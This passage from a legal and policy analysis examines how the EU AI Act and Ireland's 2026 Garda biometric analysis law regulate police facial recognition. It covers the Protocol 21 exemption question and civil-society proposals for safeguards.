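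The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. Each time they use it, they must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. They may not arrest someone, or make any other decision that harms a person legally, based only on the software's output.

In an urgent case the police can start without authorisation and postpone registration, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The Act contains no similar exception for the rights assessment or the national law, so a force cannot use an emergency to introduce live facial recognition in a country that has no law allowing it.

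Police also cannot avoid the ban by holding footage back for a few minutes and calling the search retrospective. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that identification still counts as real-time after a minor artificial delay. Officers can still identify a person in front of them who refuses to give a name, and they do not need authorisation under the Act to do so, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) in the Council of the European Union text.

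### Recorded footage under Article 26(10)

The rules for retrospective identification are much looser. Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems, contains them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a European Commission page, police who use retrospective identification to search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but need not show that the case is urgent. A judge can approve the request, and so can an administrative authority if its decision is binding and a court can review it.

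Article 26(10) requires each use to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but it has no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Police may not search in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a missing person. As with live use, they may not make a decision against someone based only on the software's output. They must record each search in the police file and report on their use every year.

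The most important exception is that police need no authorisation under Article 26(10) for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Parliament's draft had required a judge's approval in each case, so this exception also made the group's May 2023 description of the rules on recordings out of date.

These rules do not yet bind police. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

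### One suspect, sought live and in recordings

Suppose police in a country fully bound by the Act suspect a man of armed robbery and expect him to pass through a railway station on Friday afternoon. To look for him with live facial recognition, they need a national law that allows its use for armed robbery, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must also complete a rights assessment and register the system. They then ask a judge to authorise the use of the station cameras that afternoon, with his face on the watchlist. The cameras will scan every passenger. If officers learn that he is arriving in ten minutes, they can start at once and request authorisation by the next day. They could not use live facial recognition to look for him if they suspected him only of shoplifting.

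Now suppose he has already passed through, and the police have a week of recordings from the station. They can run his photograph through the footage to trace his movements, and request authorisation within 48 hours. They could do this for shoplifting too, if it were strictly necessary. The software will process the faces of a week's passengers, far more than the live search would have scanned in one afternoon. This is the group's strongest objection to distinguishing between live and retrospective use.

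The police might instead have only a still of an unknown robber from a shop camera. If they compare it with their custody photographs to get a name, this is probably an initial identification, which needs no authorisation. A false match at this stage can lead to a wrongful arrest, as it did for Robert Williams in Detroit. The Act would forbid an arrest based on such a match alone, but nobody outside the police would have to approve the search.

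### Whether the Act binds Ireland

The claim that Ireland "will be subject to" the Act is right for most of the Act, but much more doubtful for the rules on police facial recognition, which were the ones that mattered to the group.

The reason is that every EU law needs a legal basis in the EU treaties, and the AI Act has two. Most of its prohibitions rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. The ban on live identification by police rests on Article 16, which concerns data protection, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*.

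Ireland stays out of new EU measures on policing and criminal justice unless it opts in, under the *Protocol (No 21) on the Position of the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Article 6a of the protocol covers data protection rules based on Article 16 of the treaty. These rules do not bind Ireland when its authorities process personal data for activities under the treaty's chapters on police and criminal justice cooperation, unless Ireland is bound by the EU cooperation rules that require compliance with them.

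According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 40*, Ireland is exempt on these terms from parts of the AI Act, including the ban on live police identification, the detailed conditions in Article 5(2) to (6), and Article 26(10) on recordings. Where the exemption applies, the Act does not forbid gardaí to use live facial recognition or require them to seek authorisation for a retrospective search.

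The condition at the end matters, because Denmark's similar exemption in the next recital lacks it. European police forces exchange facial images through the Prüm II system, for instance, and Biometric Update's *Ireland to share face biometrics with EU to tackle crime* reports that Ireland is to take part. If gardaí searched for a face through that system, they might have to follow the Act's rules, because the cooperation rules would bind Ireland. If they searched Dublin street footage for a local murder suspect, the exemption would probably apply. Recital 40 would achieve very little if the protocol did not cover such searches, since the rules it lists mostly concern what police do in their own country. A lawyer could still argue that a purely domestic search is not police cooperation and so falls outside the protocol.

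The Irish government has taken the opposite view. In February 2025 the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, told parliament that Protocol 21 "does not arise", because it applies only to laws based on Title V, the part of the treaty that covers policing and justice. McLaughlin (2025) quotes this answer in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, and states that the Act will apply "in full" to Ireland.

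The minister's answer is hard to reconcile with the protocol. Article 6a expressly covers rules based on Article 16 of the treaty, which is not in Title V. McLaughlin reasons that the Act is a regulation, and regulations normally apply directly in every member state. But a treaty protocol can make an exception. McLaughlin also points out that an earlier EU directive on police data contains a similar recital and that Ireland adopted its rules anyway. This shows only that Ireland can choose to follow such rules. The law firm William Fry concludes in *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions* that Ireland is exempt, though it pays little attention to the condition about cooperation rules.

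The exemption considerably weakens the group's legal argument. Even if an Irish law allowed live identification for purposes outside Article 5, the conflict would not necessarily invalidate it. The protocol was in force long before 2022, but the group did not mention it in either of that year's letters to ministers or in the May 2023 briefing. This was a significant omission, since several of the signatories were lawyers.

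The group did have a good political reply, because ministers and officials kept promising to comply with the Act. The department gave this assurance in November 2022, and in June 2026 O'Callaghan was still telling parliament that the Act was directly effective, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. After these assurances, ministers could hardly use the exemption to defend a law that fell short of the Act.

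The exemption also leaves much of the Act in place. Ireland is still bound by the ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Gardaí will also have to meet the other duties in Article 26, including having trained people oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. Irish data protection law, which implements the earlier police directive, separately restricts their use of biometric data, so the group's demand that the state prove strict necessity never depended on the Act.

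## Whether the safeguards are enough, 2024 to 2026

Farries does not appear to have published a statement on the final AI Act. The closest documents are a submission on the Irish bill, which she wrote with the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane in January 2024, and the INCLO principles that Farries later helped to draft.

### The conditions of January 2024

Birhane and Farries wanted the Department of Justice to meet several conditions before gardaí used any system. It should:

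- consult the public, especially marginalised communities, along with civil society and independent experts, and give reasons if it rejected their advice;
- set minimum levels of performance, established by an independent auditor;
- stop gardaí from searching with poor-quality images;
- publish a data protection impact assessment;
- limit who else could receive the data, and for what purpose;
- tell people in advance when, where, why and how gardaí would use the technology, and how to have their data corrected or erased.

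Most of this came from a 2023 audit of police facial recognition by Radiya-Dixit and Neff. Birhane and Farries named some measures for the auditor to use, including precision (the share of matches that are right) and the false positive rate, but gave no figures. They were right to ask for both, because the South Wales cameras would have passed a 1% limit on false positives even though most of their matches were wrong.

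Their strictest condition concerned secrecy. They wrote that gardaí should not use the technology if the criteria were unmet, particularly if the software was proprietary or independent auditors could not inspect the model and its training data. Taken literally, the condition on proprietary software would exclude most commercial products, even if the company let auditors inspect its model in confidence. Still, the submission implies that gardaí could use a system that met every condition, whereas the May 2023 briefing listed similar requirements but opposed the technology anyway.

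### INCLO's principles

INCLO's 2025 report returns to outright opposition, but Cronin and colleagues also set out 18 principles as the "bare minimum" for places where police do use facial recognition. On most points these are stricter than the AI Act:

| | INCLO's principles | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live cameras | Banned | Allowed for three purposes, if national law permits |
| Recorded video | Banned | Allowed when investigating a specific offence, however minor, if strictly necessary |
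| Approval | A judge beforehand. In urgent cases, a senior officer outside the investigation, with a request to a judge within 48 hours | Live: a judge or independent authority beforehand, or a request within 24 hours if urgent. Recordings: a request beforehand or within 48 hours, but none for some initial identifications |
| Acting on a match | Police need independent evidence, and a witness picking the person from a line-up is not enough | Police may not rely on the match alone |

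INCLO's summary list prohibits only live use, but the full text of the same principle covers "live or recorded moving images". This would prevent police from searching hours of street footage, the use McEntee had emphasised, but they could still search from a photograph.

The rule on line-ups addresses a failure that has already happened. Detroit police held Michael Oliver for almost three days after software returned him as a suspect and a witness picked him out of a photo line-up. Oliver has a face tattoo, and the suspect in the photograph had none. Police in a case like this could argue that they had met the AI Act's test because they had a witness as well as a match. INCLO's rule is better because a witness shown a lookalike chosen by software may well repeat the software's mistake.

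INCLO also wants police to give defendants the source code, the original image and the full list of candidates. A New Jersey appeal court had already ruled in June 2023 that a defendant, Francisco Arteaga, was entitled to all of these.

Other principles are less carefully drafted. One would forbid police to identify anyone with no evidentiary link to a crime, which seems to rule out searches for missing people unless police suspect a crime. Another forbids a new use that is "neither strictly necessary nor proportionate". Taken literally, this permits a use that fails only one of the two tests, which INCLO almost certainly did not intend.

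Wanting a ban is consistent with wanting less harm where there is no ban, but pursuing both poses a tactical problem. Cronin and colleagues themselves ask whether calls for training and oversight "ultimately serve to green-light FRT use by police". A minister could adopt the easier principles and cite INCLO's support for them, but would have little reason to adopt the harder ones, because INCLO would oppose the result anyway. However, a government that followed all 18 principles would have to give up live cameras and video searches, which are much of what police want from the technology.

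### Irish scrutiny in 2024

The Irish parliament's justice committee held a hearing on the draft law on 13 February 2024 and published a report with 32 recommendations two weeks later. The Data Protection Commission, the ICCL, Digital Rights Ireland and academics were among those who wanted to know how gardaí would use the technology and which databases they would search, according to Biometric Update's *Report released by Justice Committee on An Garda Síochána facial recognition bill*. Speakers at the hearing disagreed, and one argued for considering situations where police could use the technology "in a human rights compliant way". The Garda's chief information officer, Andrew O'Sullivan, told the committee that gardaí had "absolutely no intention of doing real time facial recognition", according to The Irish Times' *Academics warn of facial recognition technology’s ‘chilling effects’ and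 potential social harm* (2024).

In June the government's own AI Advisory Council advised it not to buy or deploy facial recognition until independent experts had tested the technology in conditions relevant to Irish policing (*Advice to Government*, 2024). If the government did legislate, the Council wanted approval of each deployment by trained judges, regular independent audits, and detailed rules in secondary legislation instead of a code of practice. It also warned against relying on human review.

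To illustrate the bias in the algorithm that gardaí had cited, the Council imagined a full Croke Park, Dublin's 82,300-seat stadium. At the algorithm's tested error rates, a search would produce about 10 false matches if everyone there were a European man aged 20 to 35, and about 584 if everyone were a West African woman. The difference is partly due to age, because the second rate is for women aged 65 to 99.

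The Council also said that no independent study had evaluated the technology in real-world uses such as body cameras and CCTV. That claim is too broad if it includes live police cameras, because Britain's National Physical Laboratory had tested them in operation. The criticism is fairer when applied to the American tests that gardaí relied on.

The Council had some ties to the campaign. Birhane sat on the subgroup that prepared the advice, and she and another Council member, Barry O'Sullivan, had signed the open letter of 2022. But the full Council of 14 approved the advice.

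### What the Irish Act of 2026 permits

The government published a different bill in December 2025, promising "strict safeguards" in the Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O’Callaghan secures Government approval to publish legislation*. It became law on 16 July 2026. Under the Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026*, passed by the Irish parliament, gardaí may carry out "biometric analysis" of material they have obtained in an investigation. They may use software to:

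- recognise and categorise people by physical or behavioural features;
- find other appearances of a particular person whom they have not identified;
- find appearances of a person they have identified, including to "localise" that person.

Gardaí may do this to investigate arrestable offences (those with a possible sentence of five years or more), to protect state security, to find missing people, or to cooperate with other police forces. They may not do it in real time. They also may not compare a face with a database of named people to identify someone, so the Act does not let them check a picture of an unknown robber against custody photographs.

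The safeguards are weaker than those Birhane and Farries asked for. The Act sets no accuracy threshold, does not prohibit the use of poor images and gives auditors no right to inspect the software. It also does not include the ban on racial profiling that McEntee promised in 2022. A member of Garda personnel must review each result and decide whether it is reliable enough to use. The Garda must share any data protection assessment of a draft code of practice with the bodies it consults, but the Act does not require it to publish the assessment. The codes of practice could fill some of these gaps.

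Gardaí do not need a judge's approval for a search, but a judge will review how they use the power and report at least once a year, including on human rights. Each search must be necessary and proportionate, but the Act presumes that it is if gardaí follow the Act and the code. This is close to circular, because following the Act already includes meeting that test. The presumption could mean that people who challenge a search have to show it was unnecessary, although the expert group had wanted the burden of proof to fall on the state.

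The government came close to the Council's advice on one point. A code takes effect only through a ministerial order that both houses of parliament have approved, after a human rights assessment, public comment and consultation with the data protection regulator. This procedure makes a code similar in substance to secondary legislation.

According to *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* (2026), from the Irish newsletter The Gist, the Dáil, the lower house, passed the bill on 13 May without the power to help other police forces, and the government added it in the Seanad, the upper house, near the end of the parliamentary term. In 2022, the expert group had made a similar complaint about late amendments. The addition also lowered the threshold, since gardaí cooperating with a foreign force may search for someone suspected of any criminal offence. The Gist fears that forces elsewhere in the EU will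 send their footage to Dublin to avoid asking their own judges. The wording allows this, but no force is known to have tried, and a foreign court could still ask how its police had obtained the result.

The Act starts only when the justice minister makes an order, and he does not appear to have made one.

### "Biometric analysis" and the EU definition

The term "biometric analysis" does not appear in the AI Act. The 2023 draft had used the EU's term, "biometric identification". In a digest for members of parliament, McLaughlin warned that the change made it uncertain how the AI Act would classify the technology.

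Identification in the AI Act involves a comparison with a database of individuals, which the Irish Act narrows to "named individuals". In June 2026 Costello and Cronin, in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*, objected that EU law does not require the individuals to be named. They wrote that the European Commission's draft guidelines on biometric identification and the European data protection regulators support the broader reading. They also pointed out that the AI Act treats sorting people into biometric categories as high-risk, and that the bill did not define "localising". Gardaí might therefore be able to track someone's movements and meetings over a long period.

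Farries did not sign this article, which Biometric Update called a letter. Only Róisín Á Costello, a barrister and law lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, and Olga Cronin signed it.

Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, replied that identification involves checking a database, while analysis is a way of "filtering or sorting information". When the bill appeared, Irish Legal News' *Garda biometric analysis bill published* reported the official explanation that analysis does not seek to identify a person. But in the Seanad, O'Callaghan called analysis "trying to identify unidentified individuals", according to The Gist's *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement*. He also told senators that the Irish definition would apply "irrespective of what the AI Act says".

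The minister's distinction works better for some searches than for others. If gardaí ask software to find everyone in a red jacket, they are filtering. If they link two appearances of the same unknown man, they learn where he went but not who he is, so they arguably have not identified him. The distinction is much harder to defend when they search footage for the face of a named suspect whose photograph they already have, because a match identifies the man in the footage as the suspect. The Irish definition makes it harder still, since a database may contain as few as "one" named individual, and a single photograph of a named suspect comes close to that.

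If such searches count as identification, the AI Act's authorisation rule for recordings would apply in a country fully bound by the Act. The Gist assumes that Ireland is fully bound. But Ireland's exemption for policing probably covers purely domestic searches, which weakens the charge that the Irish Act breaks EU law. The exemption is least likely to cover searches under the late amendment, because they involve cooperation with other police forces.

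The authorisation rule for recordings is a duty on users of high-risk systems, so the EU's postponement of such duties to December 2027 almost certainly covers it. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* describes a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products as a safety component. If the minister brings the Irish Act into force before December 2027, gardaí could search recordings without an EU authorisation rule until then, even if Ireland turns out not to be exempt. Existing data protection law would still apply.

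Costello and Cronin thought the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 might supply some of the missing safeguards. According to the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the bill sets up the authorities and penalties through which the AI Act will operate in Ireland. This would help enforce the EU's rules, but Costello and Cronin recognised that the definitions in the police law would also need rewriting.

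### Verdicts on the AI Act

Most campaigners judged the final AI Act against the complete ban that the European Parliament had voted for. EDRi called it "disappointingly full of holes", though it saw new opportunities to oppose mass surveillance in public spaces. Amnesty International, responding to the provisional deal of December 2023, called the failure to agree a full ban "a hugely missed opportunity". It also objected, in *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, that European companies could still export technologies too harmful to use at home. The ban on live identification covers only its use, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains, so a company does not break that ban by selling a system inside the EU either.

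Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, complained that negotiators had dropped the promised limit to serious crime. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he warned that the law "paves the way" for mass surveillance wherever governments want it. He was right about the limit for recordings, but live searches for suspects are still restricted to listed crimes.

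The negotiators were more positive. Brando Benifei, who co-led the talks for Parliament, said that "the effort was worth it", according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the limits on police use as one of the law's achievements, which is reasonable given that the Commission's proposal was looser.

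Events since then have given some support to EDRi's fear that the exceptions would become a blueprint. In 2024 EDRi wrote that no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had begun using it by 1 October 2026. This does not show that the AI Act encouraged Italy, which might have done the same without the Act and under fewer conditions.

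Ireland is the clearer example. In December 2025, less than two years after Andrew O'Sullivan had ruled out real-time use, the cabinet approved drafting a second law to cover both retrospective and live identification against a database. McLaughlin quotes the department's assurance that the purposes for live use "will comply with Article 5 of the EU AI Act". The government is using the EU's exceptions as a guide to what it may allow, much as EDRi predicted. Yet Ireland is probably exempt from Article 5, in which case the government could have proposed wider purposes and the AI Act is limiting its plans anyway.
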